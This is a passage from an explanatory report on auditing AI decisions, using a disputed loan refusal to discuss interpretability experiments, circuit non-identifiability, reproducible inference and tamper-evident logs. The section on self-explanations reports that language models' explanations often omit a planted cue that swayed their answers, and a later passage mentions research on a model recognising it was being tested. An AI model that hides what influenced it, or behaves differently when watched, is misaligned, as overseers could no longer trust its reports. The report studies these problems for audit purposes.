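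The method can help with the two lending models. Suppose the expert believes that the network divides debts by income and then combines this ratio with credit history. The expert could copy the activations thought to hold the ratio from another borrower's run into the applicant's run, then compare the new score with the simple model's prediction. If the network instead matches whole files against past borrowers, it may never calculate the ratio separately, and many of the predictions should be wrong.

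Probing, a more common technique, provides weaker evidence. A probe is a small program trained to read information, such as the debt ratio, from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

They also applied interchange interventions to two networks that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every" and "not every". One network was right 88% of the time, and its internal steps partly matched a procedure from formal logic. The other was right 46% of the time, and the researchers found no such match. Large networks usually show only partial matches, so an auditor needs to know how close a match is and how reliable that measurement is.

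### Putting an interval on the result

Researchers commonly run a few thousand interventions and report a single number. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that they first state which populations of inputs and interventions the number describes. For each test, they then pick an input and an intervention at random and record a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery from a patch. They report an interval for the average score over both populations.

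If they fix the number of tests in advance, the average will be within e of the true value with probability at least 1 − d when

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

This formula gave the number of random draws needed to measure an input's influence. With e and d both 0.05, the result is ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 draws are enough.

The guarantee fails if a researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Each sample has a 5% chance of giving a misleading interval, and every check adds another chance of this. With 20 separate samples, the chance that at least one interval is misleading is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated checks of one growing sample share data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it still exceeds 5%.

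Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, so the researcher can check the result after every test and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted probability of error, d, among the checks, giving the nth check 6d/(π²n²). These shares never add up to more than d, however long the experiment lasts. This makes the intervals wider. After 738 tests, the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 4,170 tests.

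In a second version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so the researcher can reject any value against which the gambler succeeds. This version needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 using the simpler version.

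Testing many components and reporting the best one also exaggerates the result. A basic correction divides the 5% chance of error among all the components. To measure each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to within 0.05, a researcher would need 1,732 tests per head, instead of the 738 needed for a single head.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Asiaee allows this if they keep drawing some interventions from the population they declared and give less weight to the kinds they over-sampled, so that the average still describes that population.

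The declared interventions can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping half of the 512 units in one layer, then compared the simplified network with the original while swapping internal values between two images. One simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure, but customers would learn little from it without knowing the interventions. A narrow interval also doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is right, since a different circuit might score just as well.

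### Testing whether a self-explanation uses the real cause

Hint tests show that language models often fail to mention what influenced their answers. An explanation could still draw on that influence without mentioning it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for deciding whether the computation that produces an explanation uses the cause of the answer.

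The experiments added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When prompted afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested cited the expert less than 2% of the time.

Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind with a matched null test, which repeats the procedure as closely as possible without that information. Only an effect larger than the null test's counts as evidence.

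| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Matched null test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The chosen components carried 1.85 times as much as the random ones; the standard required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation run | Copy them from a run in which the cue named a different option | Almost the same change (0.194 and 0.189) |
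| A pattern in the activations identifies the cued option, and erasing it changes the output | A pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled option labels | In one model, the scrambled pattern produced 61% to 76% of the effect |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the pattern identified the cued option very accurately, and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random pattern with similar geometry. A researcher who used only the random pattern as a control would have reported a success. But erasing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect, which showed that most of it came from the fitting procedure. The standard requires the share reproduced with scrambled labels to be reliably below half.

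Eftekharizadeh also fixed the rules in advance and analysed the final test data only once. This mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, because erasing its pattern had a clear effect on the data used to choose the design but an effect indistinguishable from zero on the test data. Replacing the pattern with the one for another option did pass, but it changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the change could explain the result.

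Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that an explanation is genuine. Failing it means only that this has not been established, because the explanation might use the cue by a route that nobody tested. This is sensible, but it limits the standard's use in a dispute. The standard can stop a lender from claiming too early that its model's explanations are genuine, but a failed test doesn't prove to an applicant that they aren't.

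### How much of a deployed model can researchers explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The examples they published were among these successes, and even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. If the same proportion held for loan decisions, an auditor would lack a satisfactory explanation for about three in four refusals. The estimate dates from March 2025, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models.

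Since then, the method has come to need less computing and has become more widely available. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let outsiders draw graphs for models whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question, drawn for a version of Google's Gemma 3 that processes images, took 20 minutes on a single high-end processor. That would be practical for a disputed decision, but not for every application a bank receives.

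Language models can now do some of the work of interpreting the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces a circuit, groups its parts and writes a description of each group. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. It found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model pick out those worth a person's attention. Auditors can search many more decisions for something odd this way, but the labels are themselves after-the-fact descriptions that need testing by intervention.

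Some analyses of newer models examine a single property. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. That work influenced his team's decision to focus on practical safety problems in current models, where they can measure whether a method helps. Similarly, an auditor could investigate whether a lending model uses an applicant's age and would not first have to explain everything else the model does.

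These experiments are also easier when the decision is a single word or number, which is simple to compare across runs. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that this kind of measurement suits narrow prediction tasks better than open-ended ones such as following instructions. A network that returns a credit score is therefore much easier to study than a language model that writes a page of reasoning before recommending a refusal.

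### What a successful experiment supports

Suppose the expert repeats the patching experiment on 738 randomly chosen loan files and finds an average recovery of 0.75, with a margin of error of 0.05. The expert can say with 95% confidence that, in this version of the network and for this population of files, the component accounts on average for 70% to 80% of the effect of halving someone's debts. The result does not cover doubling the debts, or kinds of borrowers missing from the population. The component may also account for none of the effect in some people's files, which the average would not show.

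The applicant's own result needs no uncertainty interval, because the network gives the same score whenever the expert repeats the run. But the result applies only to her file, the altered copy and the component that the expert patched. A regulator would have to test other kinds of borrower and other changes to their files to make a broader claim about how the lender's model treats debt.

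## Would two auditors find the same mechanism?

When a financial auditor reports a shortfall, a second auditor with the same books should be able to find it too. Suppose the loan applicant's expert traces her low score to the early layers of the lender's network, while the lender's expert, using the same network and software, traces it to the late layers. A regulator could hardly rely on either report without knowing why they differ. One expert may have made a mistake, or both may have done competent work and the evidence fits more than one mechanism.

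Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. Two explanations of the same behaviour, judged by the same standards, conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

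### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function that takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the results. This network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit.

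The researchers tried the two usual ways to explain the network. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then work out what its parts do. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The other is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network's neurons.

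Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and the problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off at about four functions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

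Two auditors could still find different mechanisms in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how the model completes the sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They found one circuit, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. Removing either circuit alone reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Both circuits therefore passed the usual tests of being sufficient and necessary.

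A decision may have more alternative mechanisms when the model is less confident in it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on a simpler question could change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident.

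Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. If it held for credit scores, experts would find the largest number of competing explanations for applicants just below the threshold, who may have the best reason to appeal.

### How often defensible analyses disagree

Two auditors might simply use different settings, though they would not normally search for alternatives on purpose the way Chen and colleagues did. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found that a circuit's score is highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used Miller and colleagues' software to measure how much such choices would change a statement a company might file with a regulator.

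Mahale studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on the same name-completion task, and varied seven choices:

- the objective used to search for important connections
- what replaces the activity of the parts removed
- how to corrupt the test sentences
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold that decides the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published code. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement suitable for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The main version of the statement gave the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and classed the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

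The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, n_c is the number that produced statement c, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose ten auditors examine the lender's network. Five credit the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, of which 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%, even though half the auditors gave the same answer.

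In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the early layers were responsible and the circuit was distributed. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that the late layers were responsible and the circuit was sparse. A company could have filed either statement and cited published methods for every choice behind it.

Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is stable enough to file. If π* is the share of analyses that produce the most common statement, and α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the evidence qualifies when

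π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten auditors would have to agree, so their evidence fails. The GPT-2 evidence also fails, because 41.1% is below the required 80%. A company using the rule would list the defensible options, cite a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis was right.

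However, vague statements pass this rule most easily. Every analysis would support the statement that "several parts of the network contribute", but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. A company could also leave out inconvenient options, so someone independent would need to check the list. And the analyses can all agree on a wrong answer if they share a mistake.

### What remains after standardising the analysis

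A regulator could require everyone to use the same settings. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%.

Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance, on the basic question of which layers contributed most. But random circuits of equal size had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the searches did find some real structure.

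The headline figure of 73.2% probably overstates how often careful auditors would disagree. About a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. The smallest circuits did little better than guessing between two names, so a competent auditor would be unlikely to submit one. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but that agreement is not very informative because random circuits of that size also always agreed with one another.

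The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so when the paper appeared.

### Finding a mechanism or creating one

An auditor can also find a mechanism that the network does not normally use. A concept such as age may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often patch a "direction", which is a weighted combination of internal numbers, and leave the rest of the component unchanged. A program can search for a direction that changes the output in the desired way, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the direction it finds may work by activating a normally inactive pathway.

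Their simplest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. Given x, it stores three internal values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The third value carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect because it is multiplied by 0, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, so the internal values are (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in the activity from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The first value is 4 higher in that run and the second is the same, so the patch splits the difference evenly and adds 2 to each. The internal values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third value has not changed.

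Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a block of neurons that earlier research suggested had little to do with the name task. Patching a learned direction in this block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction elsewhere in the model kept most of its effect under the same test, so the search can also find a real mechanism.

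Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They applied the same test to the third value in the toy network, which does carry the input. After they removed the part of that direction that had no effect, patching changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. They would also count the GPT-2 result as finding nothing, because the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure how much the model's preference shifts, because several components may each contribute part of a signal.

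The reply is a good reason not to rely on that one test, but it doesn't remove the worry about learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a direction's effect with the effect of copying the network's entire state at the same place. In one small model, a learned direction moved the output three times as far as copying the entire state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2.

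A search that rewards larger effects tends to pick such a part, whether or not the part isolates a concept well. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. An expert who reports an "age" direction in the lender's network should therefore report both the direction's effect and the entire state's effect. If the direction moves the score by 0.30 and the entire state moves it by 0.10, the larger number is not stronger evidence that the network uses age.

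### Can different circuits describe one computation?

Two auditors who report different circuits may have found the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models as the models copied rare or common words from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but circuits found with words of one frequency generally worked on words of another. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most test conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

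Repeating the search with equally common words also produced different circuits, which suggests that the differences came largely from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to use different components for two rules. The tests detected this difference. The researchers did not look for differences between word positions or inside individual components.

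Mahale tested whether the circuits' small size could explain the conflicting statements. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on about 60% of the sentences. But after correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, so small size is not the whole explanation.

The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose its threshold to balance circuit size against accuracy, whereas Mahale also varied the method. Even if the circuits were interchangeable, a filing that credits the early layers would still conflict with one that credits the late layers. A safer filing would describe what the results of repeated searches have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

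Some claims also don't require a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task. Two auditors who find different circuits can both be right that theirs is enough to produce the behaviour. They contradict each other only if each claims to have found the only mechanism. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network.

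Auditors need to agree on the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing two interpretations makes sense only at a fixed level, and that this requires accepting some non-identifiability. If any level were allowed, any two networks with the same outputs would count as working the same way. A regulator then couldn't distinguish a model that penalises debt from one that matches applicants with past borrowers.

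### Stating assumptions and sharing checks

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to follow a convention from economics, where someone who claims a causal effect normally states the assumptions that justify the claim. They would have interpretability papers do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
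4. Test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For a patching experiment, the assumptions might be that the circuit includes every route to the answer, that the patch does not open a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't establish any of these. Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for offering a good test score as a reason to believe the causal claim.

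None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In a wider sample of 30 papers, they found no such section either, and judged that between 19 and 26 substituted a test score for the missing assumptions. The wider result is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would rarely appear, and often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The ten papers are better evidence of a gap, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so we can't tell from them how common the gap is.

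Disclosure could also become boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose shared guidelines that researchers would develop and keep revising. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right. On their proposed platform, researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and debate which checks should become standard. Software would trace each claim to the evidence it depends on and warn anyone following the claim if that evidence failed. Their early suggestions for the guidelines include using several sets of prompts, reporting unfavourable cases and running the method on a random baseline.

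Comparing chosen neurons with random ones can be too weak a test. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Yavuz therefore recommends adding this replacement test to the usual comparison with random neurons. Before claiming that a group of neurons represents debt, a lender's expert could replace their values with those from applicants with different debts.

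Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist does not prove a study is right. Their platform also depends on researchers volunteering for work that currently brings them little credit, and the team had not yet tested whether enough would take part.

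## What must be recorded for a decision to be reconstructed later?

Input tests and experiments inside a model both require the model that scored the applicant and the file it received. By the time she appeals, the lender may have retrained the model, corrected her file and replaced its computers. To replay the decision, her expert would need a record made at the time:

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
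|---|---|
| Her file exactly as the model received it | The current file may include later corrections |
| The source and date of each entry | A credit agency may have supplied someone else's debt |
| The model version | A routine update can move a score across the threshold |
| The settings, including any written instructions to a language model | The same model can answer differently under other instructions |
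| The random seed, a starting number that fixes a program's random choices | Without it, the program may choose differently |
| The software versions and type of processor | They affect how the computer rounds its calculations |
| The exact output | The expert needs something to compare the replay with |
| The threshold | A score of 0.30 leads to a refusal only because the lender requires 0.45 |
| What staff did, including approvals and overrides | An officer may have changed the result, or a manager may have waived a check |

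For a small scoring model, these records should usually be enough to reproduce the 0.30. For a large language model, they may not be.

### Why a large model can give a different answer on a rerun

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. An operator can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the highest-scoring word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this setting on a large open model. Asked 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

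The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The result for one applicant can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

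These differences are tiny, but when two words have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word builds on that choice. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) recorded a case in which one word's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another word ahead. They also gave a model 188 tasks in which it had to call a function in another program. Changing only the other requests in the batch changed two of the calls.

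Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method was slower in a speed test on a smaller model, taking 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that making one of 11 simultaneous requests reproducible in this way cut the server's total output by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing any part that differs from the reproducible version.

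Later methods keep the fast calculations and control the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers. This produced 15% to 324% more output than the rewritten calculations. Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need protection. One version of their method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching, and the protected answers were identical in every reported test.

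A lender could now feasibly make its language model's decisions reproducible, but only while it keeps the same setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of processor or software version from their guarantee, and Qi and colleagues limit theirs to one fixed deployment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or type of processors can also change a model's answers. To reproduce a loan refusal exactly after two years, the lender might have to preserve the old hardware and software along with the model.

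If it hasn't, her expert could run the model 100 times on her file. A refusal every time would suggest that rounding did not decide her case. If the model approved her in 40 of the runs, she would have good reason to complain, since her file was the same in every run.

### How a hash chain exposes altered records

The expert also has to trust the lender's records, which the lender could have changed after she complained. A common safeguard uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. The procedure is:

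1. Write the first record and calculate a hash from its text and an agreed starting value.
2. Write the second record and calculate a hash from its text and the first record's hash.
3. Continue in the same way, so that each hash depends on every earlier record.
4. To check the log, recalculate all the hashes from the beginning and compare them with the stored ones.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but a simpler one shows how the chain works. It adds the new entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 41 and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 0. Suppose the lender records that model version 7 was in use, that the applicant had debts of £90,000 and that she scored 0.30. Her debts were £9,000, but a clerk typed an extra zero. The lender later discovers the mistake and changes the second record to hide it.

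| Record | Number in the toy function | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version 7 | 7 | 287 | 287 |
| Debts of £90,000, later changed to £9,000 | 90, then 9 | 457 | 136 |
| Score of 0.30 | 30 | 967 | 806 |

If the lender changes only the debts, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 136 but finds 457 in the log. If the lender also replaces 457 with 136, the third record no longer matches, because its stored hash of 967 was calculated using 457.

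However, a lender with the only copy of the log can also recalculate the third hash and store 806. The chain is then consistent, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. Giving hashes to outsiders solves this problem. If the lender had sent 967 to a regulator on the evening of the decision, the rebuilt chain would end in 806 instead, and the mismatch would expose the change. A hash used like this is a commitment, a short published value that binds its author to a document without revealing it. One hash commits the lender to every record up to that point, and the regulator doesn't need to hold any of them.

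Lodging hashes also exposes deletions from the end of the log. If the lender deleted the third record, the first two would still form a valid chain, but the regulator would hold a hash that matched nothing in the log. The lender can still alter records added since it last lodged a hash, so it should lodge hashes often. The chain also cannot reveal a decision that the lender never recorded, or an entry that was false when it was written. If the lender wrote "version 7" while running version 8, exposing the false entry would take a rerun or a proof of the computation.

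### When the record itself is wrong

A hash chain would have preserved the clerk's extra zero, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm wrong records can do when people cannot challenge them. The Post Office introduced this accounting software in 1999 for its local branches, which sub-postmasters ran. When Horizon showed an unexplained shortfall, the Post Office often treated the money as stolen, and many people went to prison. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) reports that the Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

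A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects. An appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists them with the years they affected branches.

According to evidence held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the court also looked at what information Horizon made available and who had remote access to it. In the trial transcript, Opus 2 International's *Alan Bates & Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), a barrister defines remote access as injecting, editing or deleting accounting data in branch accounts. The judge found that Fujitsu, which supported Horizon, had been able to do this.

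A shortfall on the screen could therefore mean that someone had taken money, that the software had made an error or that someone outside the branch had changed the figures. To tell which, a sub-postmaster needed records of the software's faults and any outside changes. In *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, the Court of Appeal recalled Fraser's findings that concerns about Horizon had not led to adequate investigation or full disclosure to the people on trial.

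In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 appeals and quashed 39 of the convictions. It held that the Post Office had presented Horizon as reliable and refused to consider any suggestion to the contrary. In doing so, the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" (judgment quoted in New Law Journal), because defendants had to show that a system they could not examine was faulty.

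Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so finding its faults didn't require a method for explaining neural networks. A hash chain might have exposed some changes to branch data, but it would also have certified the figures the bugs produced. The accused needed the fault reports and the right to use them. A lender should therefore also record complaints and known faults, and let applicants' experts see those from the period of a disputed decision.

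### Recording who approved what

The model may have worked as designed, and the fault may lie in someone's decision to use it. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording technical events and human decisions in the same log. The log would cover training, testing and changes of settings, as well as approvals, waivers of normal checks, and formal statements such as a confirmation that testing was complete. Each approval, waiver or statement would include the person responsible, the reasons, the systems covered and any conditions. If a manager had let version 7 run for two weeks without the usual bias test, the applicant's expert could see whether the refusal fell within those two weeks.

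Ojewale and colleagues built a small program that collects these entries from common tools for training and running models, links them with SHA-256 hashes and checks the chain. The program shows that developers can add such a log with few changes to their code. The team did not test whether auditors could use the log to investigate a real complaint. Lodging hashes with outside services and linking several companies' logs remain proposals.

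To protect privacy, the program stores hashes of users' requests and the model's responses, with at most a short preview. A hash can confirm that a file the lender produces is the original, but nobody can recover a lost file from its hash, so the lender would have to keep the applicant's full file elsewhere, under tighter access controls.

### Where the trail breaks in a working system

The social network X, for example, is far from having a complete record that outsiders can follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited X's released code and found thirteen places where they could trace a decision no further. As an example, they followed how the code scores a paying user's reply for someone who doesn't follow that user.

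A model missing from the release predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply. The system multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, but every weight in the released code is zero because X sets the live values elsewhere. The code then multiplies the total by a default factor of 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by another 0.75 because the post is a reply. An auditor can calculate the combined factor, 0.5625, but not the score it is applied to.

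X can also use its language model, Grok, to label posts as spam or violent, and it stores each label for later use. Bekavac and Mayer point out that running Grok again on the same post might give a different label. Even if X published the model and its instructions, an auditor would need the stored label to know what the ranking system received. A lender that uses a language model to summarise applicants' files should keep the summaries for the same reason.

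Old code can make a release look less complete than it is. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, all in code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer uses. They would have reported these as gaps if they hadn't checked which code was still in use. They want X to publish its live settings, mark unused code and update the release whenever the live system changes. Their audit covers only the released code, so it can't show what X's live system did. It also leaves out a rewritten version that X released in January 2026.

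### From tracing a decision to justifying it

An audit trail can be complete and still link to inadequate evidence. Azarang describes a release system that required AI software to be tested before each release. In one build, the field identifying the tested version was empty in all 14 evidence records. An auditor could trace the release to a set of tests but could not show that those tests were run on the released version.

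In Azarang's account, the evidence justifies a release only if four conditions hold:

- The software released is the software that the developers tested.
- The rest of the configuration also matches, including the model version, its instructions and the tools it can use.
- The test results came from this configuration and not an earlier one.
- Someone with the authority to approve the release did so, and the records date the approval after the evidence.

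A program could check these conditions and block a release that failed any of them. But even the last condition concerns only the order of the records, so it can't show that the manager read the test results before approving them.

Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and running AI models, and found none that records a hash of the full configuration by default. Of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers instead. These are weaker evidence because the system behind a number can change. On one platform, a customer's routing rules can change which model answers requests while the recorded deployment stays the same.

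A second part of the study examined 30 public software projects, including 15 known to use tools that produce signed evidence about their releases. Azarang could check the evidence for only seven of the 15, and five of those seven had the evidence their procedures promised. These records covered ordinary software releases. For AI agents, the study relies on vendors' documentation, so it does not show how often the records of working agents fall short.

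### Recording reasons as well as events

Some designs try to put the reasons for each decision in the log. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* proposes that a lender publish a diagram of how traits such as sex can affect its decisions, and mark the forbidden routes. The lender might permit an effect of sex that passes through credit scores but forbid a direct one. For each decision, the lender would then sign a packet containing the input, the prediction, the calculated effect of each route, a counterfactual statement and a hash of the diagram. If the lender later switched to a different diagram, its hash would not match the one in the packet.

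The researchers tested the idea on 10,000 invented loan applicants, measuring the share whose decision would change if their sex were different and affected the decision only through the forbidden routes. That share was 43.0% when they built direct discrimination into the data and 1.2% when they built in none. But when they left the forbidden route out of the diagram, the measured share for the discriminatory data also fell to 1.2%, and the signed packets would have preserved that misleadingly low figure. The design also assumes that the lender issues packets honestly, and no lender has yet tried it on live decisions.

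Temel (2026) proposes a similar record for robots in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*. Ten times a second, the robot logs what it detected, which sensors supported the detection, what it did, which alternatives it considered and what would have changed its choice. In one simulated case, it stopped because a person was 1.5 metres away, and recorded that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the person had been at least two metres away. Temel estimates that a full log would take 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day.

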